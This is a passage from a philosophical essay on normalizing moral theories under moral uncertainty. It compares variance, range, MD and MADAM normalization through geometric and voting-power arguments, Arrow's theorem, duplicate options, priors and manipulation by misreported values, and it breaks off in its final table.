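A theory that is indifferent between all options never affects a choice. Scaling another theory's values down toward zero brings it closer to indifference and reduces its influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore propose to measure a theory's say by its distance from indifference. They imagine that every theory starts out indifferent and is allowed to move the same distance away.

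Geometry turns this into a calculation. If there are only two options, A and B, a theory's two values are the coordinates of a point in the plane. The indifferent theories, which give A and B the same value, form a diagonal line through the origin. The shortest route from a point to this line meets it at a right angle, at the point where both coordinates equal the theory's mean value. The paper uses three theories as examples:

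| Theory | Values of A and B | Nearest indifferent theory | Distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | (−4, 1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | 3.54 | 2.5 |
| T₂ | (3, 4) | (3.5, 3.5) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| T₃ | (4, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.12 | 1.5 |

Before normalization, T₁ favours B by 5, T₂ favours B by 1 and T₃ favours A by 3. Setting each standard deviation to 1 while keeping the means moves the points to (−2.5, −0.5), (2.5, 4.5) and (3.5, 1.5). The gap between A and B is now 2 on every theory, so the choice depends only on credence, and B wins if the combined credence in T₁ and T₂ is above one half.

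With n options, a theory is a point in n-dimensional space, and the indifferent theories still form a line. Let v₁ to vₙ be the theory's values and m their mean. The squared Euclidean distance from the theory to the indifferent theory that gives every option the value a is

(v₁ − a)² + … + (vₙ − a)² = (v₁ − m)² + … + (vₙ − m)² + n(m − a)²

Only the last term depends on a, and it vanishes when a = m. The shortest distance is therefore the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean. Since the variance is that sum divided by n,

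distance = √n × standard deviation

So theories at the same distance from indifference have the same variance. The paper states that the distance equals the standard deviation, omitting the √n. This error is harmless when n is fixed, because √n is then the same for every theory. But if someone averaged distances over choices with different numbers of options, a choice among 200 options would count ten times as much as a choice between two with the same standard deviation.

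Other ways of measuring distance lead to other normalizations. The l1 distance, also known as taxicab distance, adds up the absolute differences:

|v₁ − a| + … + |vₙ − a|

If more values lie above a than below it, raising a slightly shortens more of the differences |vᵢ − a| than it lengthens. Their sum, the l1 distance, is therefore smallest when a is the median, where it equals n times the MADAM statistic. The l-infinity distance is the largest of these differences. It is smallest when a is halfway between the best and worst values, where it equals half the range. Equalizing l1 distance therefore gives MADAM normalization, and equalizing l-infinity distance gives range normalization.

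All three methods scale theories identically in the two-option picture, but they can differ when there are more options. Suppose a two-level theory gives four options the values 0, 0, 6 and 6, and a graded theory gives them 0, 3, 3 and 6.

| Distance used | Two-level theory | Graded theory | Factor by which to stretch the graded theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 (MADAM) | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Euclidean (variance) | 6 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
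| l-infinity (range) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

### Why Euclidean distance?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that Euclidean distance is not obviously right and that this argument alone does not establish variance. The three distances belong to an infinite family, in which one raises each difference to some power, adds up the results and takes the corresponding root. The powers 1 and infinity stand out because they are the ends of the family. The power 2 stands out, they say, because it alone makes the space the same in every direction, so rotating it changes no distances.

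No obvious moral principle requires a theory's influence to stay the same under rotation, which replaces the values of A and B with mixtures of the two. Neutrality between options requires only that swapping the options' labels leaves distances unchanged, and every member of the family meets that requirement.

The informal idea of spending credit doesn't clearly favour Euclidean distance either. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that a theory can have more say in two ways, by giving one option a more extreme value or by also setting a second option apart from the rest. Suppose there are ten options, and a theory gives one of them the value x and the others 0. If it gives a second option the value x as well, its l1 distance from indifference doubles, its Euclidean distance grows by a third, and its l-infinity distance doesn't change. The lack of change counts against l-infinity distance, and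 so against range. But if each move away from indifference uses a proportionate amount of credit, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say, then moving two options should presumably use twice as much as moving one, which matches l1 distance and so leads to MADAM.

A theorem from voting theory looks like better support. In *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) wanted a neutral way to measure how far apart two people's preferences are, and they set two conditions. First, relabelling the candidates must not change any distance. Second, if Alice and Betty rank two gambles the same way, all the preferences along the shortest path between theirs must also rank them that way. With four or more candidates, only one distance of the smooth kind called Riemannian meets both conditions, apart from the choice of unit. To compute it, one shifts and rescales each person's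 utilities so that they sum to zero and their squares sum to one, which puts everyone on a sphere, and measures along the surface.

That rescaling is variance normalization, up to a constant factor. But the theorem gives no reason to use it when adding up values. The distance between two people on the sphere is the angle between them, and the cosine of that angle is the correlation between their utilities. Doubling one person's utilities doesn't change the correlation. So the theorem can settle how much two theories disagree, but not how large each theory's values should be when MEC combines them. Durand and colleagues themselves say the rescaled numbers cannot be used to compare gains and losses between people. In their example, switching from one candidate to another gives one person a gain of 0.71 and another a loss of 0.35, but this doesn't mean the gain is larger than the loss.

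General requirements on rescaling don't single out variance either. In *How to standardize (if you must)*, D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci (2017) studied how to compare figures from different groups, such as citation counts in mathematics and in clinical research. One of their conditions is that a rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the gaps within each group. Together, the conditions allow a rescaling to use at most two independent statistics of a group, in effect one for its location and one for its spread. The standard deviation, the range and the median absolute deviation all qualify as the measure of spread, so the case for variance needs an argument about influence itself.

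### Adding a sliver of credence

The second argument draws on voting theory, where a person's voting power is the probability that her vote decides an election when all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Theories have different credences instead of one vote each. If all credences were multiples of 10 per cent, one could imagine an electorate of ten voters, and if they were multiples of 1 per cent, an electorate of a hundred. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take this to the limit. They start from complete uncertainty about how a person's credence will be distributed among the theories, add a tiny amount of credence p to one theory, and ask how much this changes her decisions.

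Suppose the rest of her credence puts B ahead of A by g, while the theory in question puts A ahead of B by d. The extra credence reverses the order if

p × d > (1 − p) × g

so g must be below pd/(1 − p), which for small p is close to pd. The chance that g falls in such a narrow band is nearly proportional to the band's width, and therefore to d. If the reversal happens, the gain according to the theory is also d. So the expected gain is proportional to d × d, or d².

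For example, suppose the gap on the rest of her credence is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 in B's favour and 10 in A's, and p is 0.001. The chance of a reversal is about 0.005 per cent if d is 1 and 0.015 per cent if d is 3. The expected gain is nine times as high when d is 3, because reversals are three times as likely and each is worth three times as much.

Averaging over all pairs of options gives the two candidate statistics. The average of |d| is the mean absolute difference, so equalizing the chance of changing a decision leads to MD normalization. The average of d² is exactly twice the variance, so equalizing the expected gain leads to variance normalization. For the two-level and graded theories, the sums over the six pairs of options are:

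| | Two-level theory | Graded theory | Factor by which to stretch the graded theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences (MD) | 24 | 18 | 1.33 |
| Sum of squared differences (variance) | 144 | 72 | 1.41 |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalize gains. According to utilitarianism, changing a decision about a pinprick matters far less than changing one about a million deaths, and counting changed decisions ignores this. Ordinary studies of voting power also ignore it, but mostly because ballots don't show how strongly voters feel. The theories in this debate do specify how much each decision matters, and the argument takes their values as given, so misreporting doesn't arise.

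### The self-consistency condition

A probability means the same thing for every theory, but each theory measures gains in its own units, and finding a common unit is the problem that normalization is supposed to solve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues address this by requiring that gains be measured on the same scale that is used to make decisions.

They say this doesn't sound like a strong constraint, but the argument depends on it completely. Suppose someone multiplies a theory's values by k when she makes decisions and by u when she measures gains. If σ is the standard deviation of the original values, the expected gain is proportional to

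k × u × σ²

Unless k and u must be the same, any normalization passes the test. A defender of range normalization could set k to 1 divided by the range and then choose whatever u makes the products equal. If k and u must be the same, the product is k²σ², which is equal across theories only if k is inversely proportional to σ, as it is in variance normalization.

The condition is reasonable, since it would be odd to make decisions on one scale and judge them by another. But it gives MD an advantage that the paper doesn't discuss. The claim that two theories have equal influence under MD makes sense before anyone has chosen a common scale, whereas the claim that they gain equally under variance makes sense only on the scale the argument is trying to justify. Someone who thinks the theories really are incomparable may find MD's version of equal say easier to understand, even though it treats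 the pinprick and the million deaths alike.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The formal result covers any countable set of options, with each choice involving finitely many of them. It uses two probability distributions, one over the choices the person might face and one representing her initial uncertainty about the normalized values that the rest of her credence will produce. Under the assumptions below, a method equalizes the chance of changing a decision if and only if it is MD normalization, and it equalizes the expected gain, measured self-consistently, if and only if it is variance normalization. Both the MD and the variance weight each option by its probability of being available.

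- Smoothness: the probabilities of different values must vary without sudden jumps. If the rest of her credence were certain to be indifferent between all options, any sliver of credence would settle the choice, however thin. The chance would jump straight from 0 to 1, leaving no rate of increase to equalize.
- Boundedness: the chance of a change per unit of added credence must have a finite average over choices. Otherwise the contributions of different choices could add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.
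- Ignorance about options: relabelling the options must leave all the probabilities of their values unchanged.
- Ignorance about values: the probability density must be above zero for almost every combination of values, which is meant to ensure that near ties can happen.
- Ignorance about choices: whether one option is available must be independent of which others are.

In a choice among many options, adding a small credence p in a theory matters only if it changes which option ranks first. The chance that it affects three options at once shrinks with p², so only pairs matter as p approaches zero. The proof then multiplies the chance that B ranks first by the chance that A and B swap places, as if these were independent. They aren't, because many swaps happen lower in the ranking. But the proof assumes that the options are interchangeable, so the correction is the same for every pair in a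 choice of a given size, and the theorem still holds.

### When theories agree

Ignorance about options is a strong assumption. It implies that, before the small amount of extra credence is added, killing a stranger is as likely to rank highest as any other act. Real moral theories agree about a great deal, and this agreement changes which decisions the extra credence can affect.

In one example, a person chooses whether to eat vegetables or meat and whether to kill a stranger. One theory forbids only killing, and another forbids only eating meat.

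| | Vegetables, no killing | Meat, no killing | Vegetables, killing | Meat, killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing theory | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Meat theory | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both theories have a variance of 1. Suppose the rest of her credence is in theories that firmly condemn killing but disagree about meat. The two killing options then have no chance of ranking first, so she only has to decide what to eat. A little extra credence in the meat theory can settle that, while extra credence in the killing theory changes nothing. Equal variance therefore hasn't given the two theories equal influence as the second argument defines it.

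One could reply that the ignorance is deliberate, because equal say is a rule for setting up the decision procedure before looking at what the theories recommend. Similarly, a voter in a safe constituency has one vote like everyone else, and few people think she should have more, even though her vote almost never decides anything. Equal say in this sense is a coherent ideal, but it is weaker than the one that motivated the principle, which was equal influence over the decisions a person actually makes.

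But correcting for agreement would be worse. Equalizing actual influence would mean weighting each pair of options by the chance that the rest of her credence is nearly tied between them. The killing theory doesn't distinguish between the two options in contention, so its weighted spread would be almost zero and its values would have to be multiplied enormously. It would then outweigh all the other theories in any choice where killing was at issue. The assumption of ignorance describes moral opinion poorly, but it keeps widely shared views from being scaled up this much.

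Correlation also matters when theories come in families. Suppose ten theories split a credence of 0.5 equally, and each has a standard deviation of 1. If their values are uncorrelated, they partly cancel out, and their joint contribution to expected choiceworthiness has a standard deviation of 0.16. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the figure is 0.48, three times as large. Some difference is appropriate, because theories that agree should reinforce one another. But if the person can compare the ten theories with each other, she could instead average them into one theory and normalize that. The standard deviation of the contribution would then be 0.5 in both cases. The result can therefore depend on whether she counts the family as one theory or ten, and a similar dependence is a standard complaint against My Favourite Theory.

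The assumption of ignorance about choices is doubtful because options tend to come in groups. Someone who can lie can usually tell the truth instead, for example, while many other pairs of options are never available together. The theorem still counts the difference in value that a theory assigns to two options nobody could face together, if each is likely enough to be available separately. Much of a theory's variance could come from such differences, leaving little for the choices people actually make.

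### How independent the two arguments are

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues rest their case on the two arguments together. Variance normalization follows from what they regard as the most natural version of each, and they say that no other method has support from both. This carries some weight because an objection to the geometric argument's use of Euclidean distance, or to the voting-power argument's self-consistency condition, doesn't affect the other argument.

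Both arguments can also support MD, though, if the choice of distance is open. One can define the distance between two theories by subtracting one theory's values from the other's, taking the mean absolute difference between pairs of the resulting numbers, and adding the absolute value of their mean. This meets the mathematical requirements for a distance and treats all options alike. The nearest indifferent theory again has the original theory's mean value, which makes the added term zero, so the distance from indifference equals the MD statistic. This distance is artificial, and hardly anyone would choose it without having MD in mind. Still, it shows that whether variance is the only method supported by both arguments depends on how natural one finds the Euclidean distance. No choice of distance does the same for max-mean or mean-min, because the distance from indifference must be the same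 for a theory and its mirror image, and those statistics can differ between the two.

The paper states its conclusion with varying confidence. It calls the conclusion tentative twice in the opening pages, and its abstract says that variance "most plausibly" gives equal say while other assumptions lead to other methods. The closing section calls variance "the uniquely best statistical normalization method", without that qualification. *Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill and colleagues, describes variance as strongly supported by the principle of equal say and presents both arguments as leading to it, but omits the versions that favour MADAM or MD.

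The tentative wording fits the arguments better. They make a good case for variance over max-mean, mean-min and range, but give it only a slight advantage over MD. That advantage depends mostly on whether equal say should take account of how much a changed decision matters, and on whether gains can be compared meaningfully across theories that share no unit.

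## How the result depends on which options are counted

Every statistical method computes its statistic over a set of options, and the arguments for variance take that set as given. A narrow normalization uses only the options available now, so it sets a new exchange rate between theories for each choice, as Lockhart's rule does. A broad normalization uses all the options the decision-maker might ever face and keeps one exchange rate for all her choices. Sen introduced these terms in his work on comparing people's preferences.

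Sepielli suggested that a broad method should cover every conceivable option. But on many theories an option's value depends on what else is available. For example, saving one stranger at great risk to yourself may be admirable, but it may be wrong if you could have saved two at the same risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, therefore evaluate each option as part of a particular choice. They compute the range or variance for every set of options the person might face, then average the results, giving more weight to more probable sets.

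### Narrow methods can go in circles

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad methods, partly because every narrow one can give circular advice. Their proof uses three options and three theories:

| | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only two options are available and they count equally, each theory has a single gap in value, and each method rescales that gap to the same size for every theory. The theories then differ only in which option they favour, so MEC picks the option whose supporting theories have more total credence.

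- Between A and B, theories R and T favour B, which wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
- Between B and C, theories R and S favour C, which wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
- Between C and A, theories S and T favour A, which wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

The person should therefore choose B over A, C over B and A over C. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with credence in place of votes.

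The circle arises because narrow methods discard information about the size of the differences between options. On R, C is better than A by 2, while on S and T, A is better than C by only 1. If the statistic is calculated from all three options, the three theories have the same spread under every method, so their values need no rescaling. The expected values are then 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C. A broad method based on these three options would rank C above B and B above A, whichever of them were available.

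Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it even more important that some choices matter more on one theory than on another. A white lie might matter little on utilitarianism but a great deal on Kantianism. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in Kantianism, and must either lie or tell the truth. If the lie would make anyone even slightly happier, every narrow method recommends it. Narrow methods ignore stakes when there are only two options, yet sensitivity to stakes was a main reason for preferring MEC to My Favourite Theory.

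*Moral Uncertainty* tentatively favors narrow methods. To the charge that these methods make false comparisons between theories, MacAskill and colleagues reply that if two theories are incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake in a given choice, so a narrow method can't get that fact wrong. This is a good reply, but narrow methods also discard information that doesn't depend on comparing theories. For example, utilitarianism's own scale shows that a white lie matters very little compared with other choices, and a narrow method ignores this.

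### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about rules that turn several people's rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. No rule that works for every possible combination of rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
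- No dictator: there is no single person whose preferences always prevail.

Sen extended Arrow's theorem in 1970 to people whose preferences have interval scales but no common unit, which is the case that matters for moral theories. Suppose the verdict on A and B may depend only on the values that theories assign to those two options. Because each theory's unit and zero are arbitrary, its two values show only which option it ranks higher. The rule can therefore use only rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

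Statistical normalization methods keep unanimity. The difference in expected choiceworthiness between A and B is

the sum over theories of pᵢ × [CWᵢ(A) − CWᵢ(B)] / Sᵢ

If A is better than B on every theory, every term is positive whatever the Sᵢ are, so A ranks above B. Since the methods also have no dictator, they must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. They do so because each Sᵢ depends on the values of options other than A and B.

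Independence of irrelevant alternatives, applied to choices, means that adding an option nobody would choose doesn't change which of the others is chosen. In a violation described by MacAskill and colleagues, Jason must hire one of three candidates but is unsure which considerations are morally relevant. He has credence 0.3 in a virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C, credence 0.3 in a view that counts only qualifications and ranks them B, C, A, and credence 0.4 in a consequentialist view that ranks them C, A, B. If neighbouring candidates are equally far apart on each view, every narrow method picks C. But if A withdraws, Jason should hire B, because the views that rank B above C have a combined credence of 0.6. Variance voting made a similar reversal in a simulated trolley problem in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) after the researchers added a "doomsday" option that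 no theory would choose.

A broad method avoids such reversals as long as its background set stays fixed, because Jason would then use the same exchange rate whether or not A applied. It still violates Arrow's condition, since that exchange rate depends on the values of options other than B and C. Schlag (2023) points out that Arrow's axioms prevent overall preferences from depending on the menu or on preferences about things outside it. Narrow methods violate the first restriction, and broad methods violate the second. Schlag argues that both restrictions are too strict because context matters, and weakens them to allow for it.

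Any common scale may have to depend to some extent on which other options are counted. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, quote an argument that independence of irrelevant alternatives must fail if comparisons between people have to be based on their preferences alone, because we can tell whether one person prefers x to y more strongly than another does only by looking at how each of them compares x and y with other things. Dhillon and Mertens then weaken Arrow's axioms, mainly by dropping the requirement that the overall ranking ignore how strong people's preferences are. They prove that the only rule that meets the weakened axioms is range normalization followed by adding up. Range normalization therefore has an axiomatic defence too, although it does badly on equal say.

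MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how much these violations count against narrow methods. They doubt that the usual objections, that such violations could lead to a series of bad trades or encourage tactical voting, apply to someone weighing moral theories. Even so, Jason would have trouble explaining to C why A's withdrawal meant C didn't get the job.

### Duplicate options

Variance also depends on how finely one divides the options. In an example that MacAskill and colleagues credit to the philosopher Graham Oddie, Sophie can flick a switch to divert a runaway train. Under the Borda rule, she should flick the switch if there is only one way to do it, but do nothing if she can flick it to the left or to the right with the same result.

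The same thing can happen under variance normalization. Suppose there are three options:

| | x | y | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (credence 0.68) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Theory 2 (credence 0.32) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Option w loses under every method. Options x and y differ by 1 on both theories, so x wins if 0.68/S₁ is greater than 0.32/S₂. The standard deviations are 0.816 and 0.408, so x wins by 0.833 to 0.784.

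Adding an exact copy of w barely changes Theory 1's standard deviation, which rises to 0.829. Theory 2's falls to 0.354, because w is exactly at that theory's mean and a copy lowers the average distance from the mean. Now x scores 0.820 and y scores 0.905, so y wins. Under range normalization, x wins both times, by 0.34 to 0.32, because a copy cannot change the best or worst value.

All six methods start out with the same threshold in this example, but only range keeps it:

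| Method | Credence in theory 1 needed for x to beat y | After w is duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Variance | 0.667 | 0.701 |
| MD | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| MADAM | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Max-mean | 0.667 | 0.714 |
| Mean-min | 0.667 | 0.600 |

As the number of copies of w increases, the threshold under variance normalization approaches 0.76.

### Armstrong's comparison of the methods

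Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, compared five of them in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* and found that range normalization does best.

| | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | MD | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a theory and its mirror image alike | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores duplicates | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ignores differences between worlds that no theory cares about | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

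In the last row, Armstrong applies the methods to policies, which are complete plans for what to do after each thing the agent might observe. Suppose an agent will face situation K or situation L, each with probability one half, and will have two options in either case. On theory 1, almost nothing matters except the choice in K, where one option is better by 1. On theory 2, the same is true of the choice in L. There are four policies, and the standard deviation of their expected values is about 0.25 on both theories.

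Suppose the agent now learns that a document in K will be written in red or blue ink, with equal probability, and that it will see the colour before acting. The colour doesn't matter morally on any theory, but there are now eight policies, because the agent could respond differently to red and blue. Half of them do the right thing in K for one colour and the wrong thing for the other, which brings their values closer to the average. Theory 1's standard deviation falls to about 0.18 while theory 2's stays at 0.25, so variance normalization stretches theory 1's values by an extra factor of 1.41. With a hundred equally likely colours, the factor would be 10. The range doesn't change, because the best and worst policies are still those that do the right thing for every colour and the wrong thing for every colour.

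Armstrong calls this a big worry, since an agent could never safely ignore irrelevant details. Even so, max-mean appeals to him most. He finds it strange that the worst possible outcome should matter as much as it does under range.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* presents tests of this kind as axioms. It rejects independence of irrelevant alternatives because that axiom conflicts with symmetry, the requirement that relabelling the options makes no difference. A commenter there would rather give up symmetry, arguing that some outcomes are much more achievable than others. They add that nobody should be able to rig the result against a theory by including impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad on that theory. Range normalization seems the most vulnerable to this, because a single extreme outcome is enough, however unlikely it is.

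### Giving options different weights

MacAskill and colleagues respond to the duplicate problem by introducing a measure over options, a set of weights that add up to 1 and are used whenever a method calls for an average. When an option turns out to be two, they share its weight. In one of their examples, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option in two raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2 if all five options count equally, but leaves both at 54 if the two new options share the old one's weight. Similarly, if w and its copy share the one-third weight that w had alone, variance normalization still selects x.

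A measure also removes the effect of the coloured ink, as long as the weights attach to options within each situation and not to whole policies. Splitting K into red and blue versions halves the weight of each option in it and leaves the variance unchanged. Armstrong's objection is therefore much weaker against the broad method that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend, which averages over choices and not policies.

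The weights could come from the decision-maker's current credences about which options she will face, but these change whenever she makes a decision or learns something, and the exchange rate between theories would change with them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using her fundamental prior instead, meaning the credences she has before taking any evidence into account. Some philosophers think a person's prior is just a psychological fact about her, while others think rationality restricts what it can be. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take no side, and say only that she will have some prior, which is enough to define a variance.

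These weights can decide the result. Let m be the weight of w, and let x and y share the rest equally. Under variance normalization, x beats y when

credence in theory 1 / credence in theory 2 > √(1 + 9m)

The minimum credence in theory 1 for x to win is just over 0.5 when w has hardly any weight and about 0.76 when w has nearly all of it. With the original credences of 0.68 and 0.32, x wins only if the weight of w is below about 39 per cent. It is hard to see how anyone could find out whether their fundamental prior meets that condition.

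### Objections to the prior

Pivato (2021), reviewing *Moral Uncertainty* by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, complains that they give no motivation or justification for their measure. Gustafsson reports the complaint and agrees that the measure is an ad hoc addition that they need to make their theory work. This is a little harsh. Any method that uses an average needs weights, and treating all options equally is also a choice of weights, which depends on how one lists the options. A measure has other uses too, such as letting the Borda rule handle infinitely many options. But these points only support having some measure, not any particular one, and the verdict on x and y depends on which one she uses.

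Gustafsson also finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on the priors she had in the past. He further objects that, under variance normalization, two people who agree about everything today, including how likely each moral theory is and what their options are, could be required to choose differently because they started from different priors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that the exchange rate can vary from person to person. They mainly want to stop it from varying over time for the same person. They add that someone who prefers to use current credences can do so and still accept their arguments for variance.

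The other objection is that weights help when an option divides into two but not when a true duplicate appears. Suppose w is donating to a charity. Donating by card and donating by bank transfer are two versions of w, and they share its weight. Donating to a different charity that is exactly as good on every theory is a new option with its own prior weight. If this option becomes available with the same weight as each of the other three, all four get a weight of one quarter after rescaling, and the choice switches from x to y as before. Gustafsson concludes that even the weighted version lets duplicates affect what a person should do.

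This objection applies to narrow methods. A broad method already counts the other charity among the options she might face, so the theories' weights don't change when it becomes available. MacAskill and colleagues, who tentatively prefer narrow methods, therefore have more reason to worry about the objection than Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do.

### Theories with no upper or lower limit

Broad methods have particular trouble with theories on which value has no limit, such as the total view. Range normalization can't handle them, and variance normalization can handle them only if the weights of extreme options shrink fast enough.

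On the total view, the value of creating N happy people is proportional to N. If the weight of that option is proportional to 1/Nᵃ, the mean is finite only when a is above 2, and the variance only when a is above 3. So if a is 2.5, variance normalization fails while MD and MADAM still work. If a is 2, all three fail.

Some natural measures have this problem. Armstrong suggests that simpler policies might get more weight. If simpler options do too, the option of creating 10¹⁰⁰ happy people will have far more weight than 1/10³⁰⁰, because a few words are enough to describe it. Unless the prior excludes such options, the weights then fall too slowly for the total view to have a variance.

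One could ignore populations above some limit, but then the limit affects the exchange rate. If a is 2.5, raising a large limit by a factor of 10,000 makes the standard deviation about ten times as large. This cuts the total view's influence on ordinary choices to about a tenth of what it was, even though those choices haven't changed. Narrow methods don't have this problem when the number of available options is finite.

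### Using the methods in practice

To apply a broad method, a person has to know roughly where her present options fall among all the options she might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that she will often have very little idea. They reply that they are trying to say which choices are correct, and that what rules people should follow when deciding is a separate question. MacAskill and colleagues give this difficulty more weight, and it is one of their two main reasons for preferring narrow methods. The other is that narrow methods deal better with theories on which some values are incomparable. This matters because even a tiny credence in such a theory can threaten to leave expected choiceworthiness undefined.

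A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests, as a compromise, using a method that works with a sample of possible actions, since nobody can list them all, and says some form of variance is probably best for this. A sample will almost never include the best and worst options, which range normalization needs. But a sample can also give a badly wrong estimate of variance. Suppose a theory's values have a standard deviation of 1, except that one option in a million is worth 10,000. The true standard deviation is then about 10. A sample of a thousand options will miss the rare ones 99.9 per cent of the time, and the estimate will then be about 1, which gives the theory ten times the influence it should have.

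A commenter in the same discussion proposed giving a dollar the same value on every theory, so that small, realistic choices, rather than remote possibilities, set the exchange rate between theories. The commenter later noticed a flaw. On many theories, each extra dollar does less good than the last, so one more dollar is worth a lot on a theory that receives little money. Equalizing the value of a dollar scales that theory down, so it receives even less money and, in the limit, none.

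Narrow methods need much less information, and some methods for training language models are narrow in the same way, since they rescale each answer's reward against other answers to the same prompt. But narrow methods are easy to use only if it is clear which options are available. The person deciding whether to tell her host a white lie could also burn down the house. Suppose that on utilitarianism the lie is worth 1, the truth 0 and burning down the house −10,000, and that on Kantianism the values are −1, 0 and −10. Under both range and variance normalization, if her credence in utilitarianism is 0.6, she should lie when the lie and the truth are the only options, but tell the truth when burning down the house also counts as one. No one would seriously consider burning down the house, but she is able to do it. If everything she is able to do counts as available, a narrow method requires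 almost as much knowledge as a broad one.

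## Misreporting and manipulation

Normalization methods take each theory's values as given, so whoever supplies the values can influence the result. When economists use these methods to add up people's preferences, people have to report those preferences and may gain by misreporting them. A moral theory has no interests and can't misreport its values, but few theories come with numbers, so someone has to assign them. A member of an ethics committee who represents Kantianism might choose its numbers to influence the outcome, and so might an engineer who builds a reward function for an AI system.

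Without normalization, a person could take over a decision by multiplying all the numbers she reports by a thousand. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) lists protection against this as one reason to normalize, and *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* makes a similar point about bargaining. Every statistical method prevents this, because the statistic it divides by grows by the same factor. A liar can gain only by changing the relative sizes of the gaps between options.

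### Every method rewards some lies

According to Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalization is immune to lying if it respects unanimity and has no dictator. This includes collective methods, which may scale a theory using the values and credences of the other theories as well as its own. Armstrong doesn't give a proof, but the claim is close to a theorem Allan Gibbard proved in 1973, which shows that if a rule can produce three or more outcomes and has no dictator, a participant's best report sometimes depends on what the others report.

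Suppose two people with equal weight have to choose between a, b and c using variance normalization. The first truly values them at 1, 0.8 and 0, and the second at 0, 1 and 0. The table shows each person's values divided by their standard deviation.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, honest | 2.31 | 1.85 | 0 |
| Second person, honest | 0 | 2.12 | 0 |
| Total | 2.31 | 3.97 | 0 |
| First person, reporting 1, 0, 0.5 | 2.45 | 0 | 1.22 |
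| Total after the lie | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.22 |

Option b wins when the reports are honest. If the first person reports 1, 0 and 0.5 instead, option a wins. She gains 0.2 on her own scale, and the second person gets one of his worst options instead of his best.

The false value for c matters as much as the one for b. An option at the mean adds nothing to the sum of squared distances, so putting c there allows a wider gap between a and b. If she had reported 1, 0 and 0, a and b would have tied at 2.12. Under range normalization a tie is the best she can do, because no report can put a ahead of b by more than the full range.

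The second person can retaliate by reporting 0, 1 and 0.5. All three options then tie at 2.45, so c could win, although both people think b is better than c. Respecting unanimity doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the preferences people report. If the tie is broken at random, the first person can expect 0.6 and the second 0.33, compared with 0.8 and 1 if both had been honest.

Random dictatorship removes the incentive to lie. It selects one person or theory, with probability equal to its weight, and takes the option which that person or theory ranks highest. A comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date* points out that this procedure is immune to lying, but a normalization based on it is not. The procedure's drawback is that it rules out compromise. In the case of the doctor with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, it would always give the whole vial to one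 patient.

### The best report under each method

Variance normalization has one advantage over the other methods. Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt showed that it resists strategic distortion in some circumstances, if the reporter doesn't know the other utility functions, though Armstrong says he didn't fully understand the result. The voting-power argument for variance implies a result of this kind.

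Suppose a reporter's true values are u and she reports r. Her report has only a small weight, and she is ignorant of the other reports in the sense which that argument assumes. For any two options A and B, the chance that she changes the decision from B to A is proportional to r(A) − r(B), and she then gains u(A) − u(B). If she reports the two in the wrong order, she may cause a change in the wrong direction, which counts as a loss. In both cases the expected gain is proportional to

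[r(A) − r(B)] × [u(A) − u(B)]

The average of this product over all pairs of options is twice the covariance of r and u. The expected gain is therefore proportional to

Cov(r, u) = SD(r) × SD(u) × correlation between r and u

She can't change SD(u), which depends on her true values, or SD(r), which variance normalization fixes. She can change only the correlation, which is highest when she reports the truth. The lie in the example has a correlation of only 0.19 with the first person's true values, so it would be worth less than a fifth as much as honesty to someone who didn't know the other reports.

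Such a lie could backfire. If the second person had valued the options at 0, 0 and 1, honest reports would have selected a, by 2.31 to 2.12 for c. With the lie, c, which is worth nothing to the first person, would have won by 3.35 to 2.45.

The other methods put different limits on r, and under each of them an ignorant reporter does best by lying. Suppose her true values for five options are 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2, with a mean of 5. The table gives her best report, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that report's expected gain as a percentage of an honest report's.

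| Method | Best report | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0 (the truth) | 100% |
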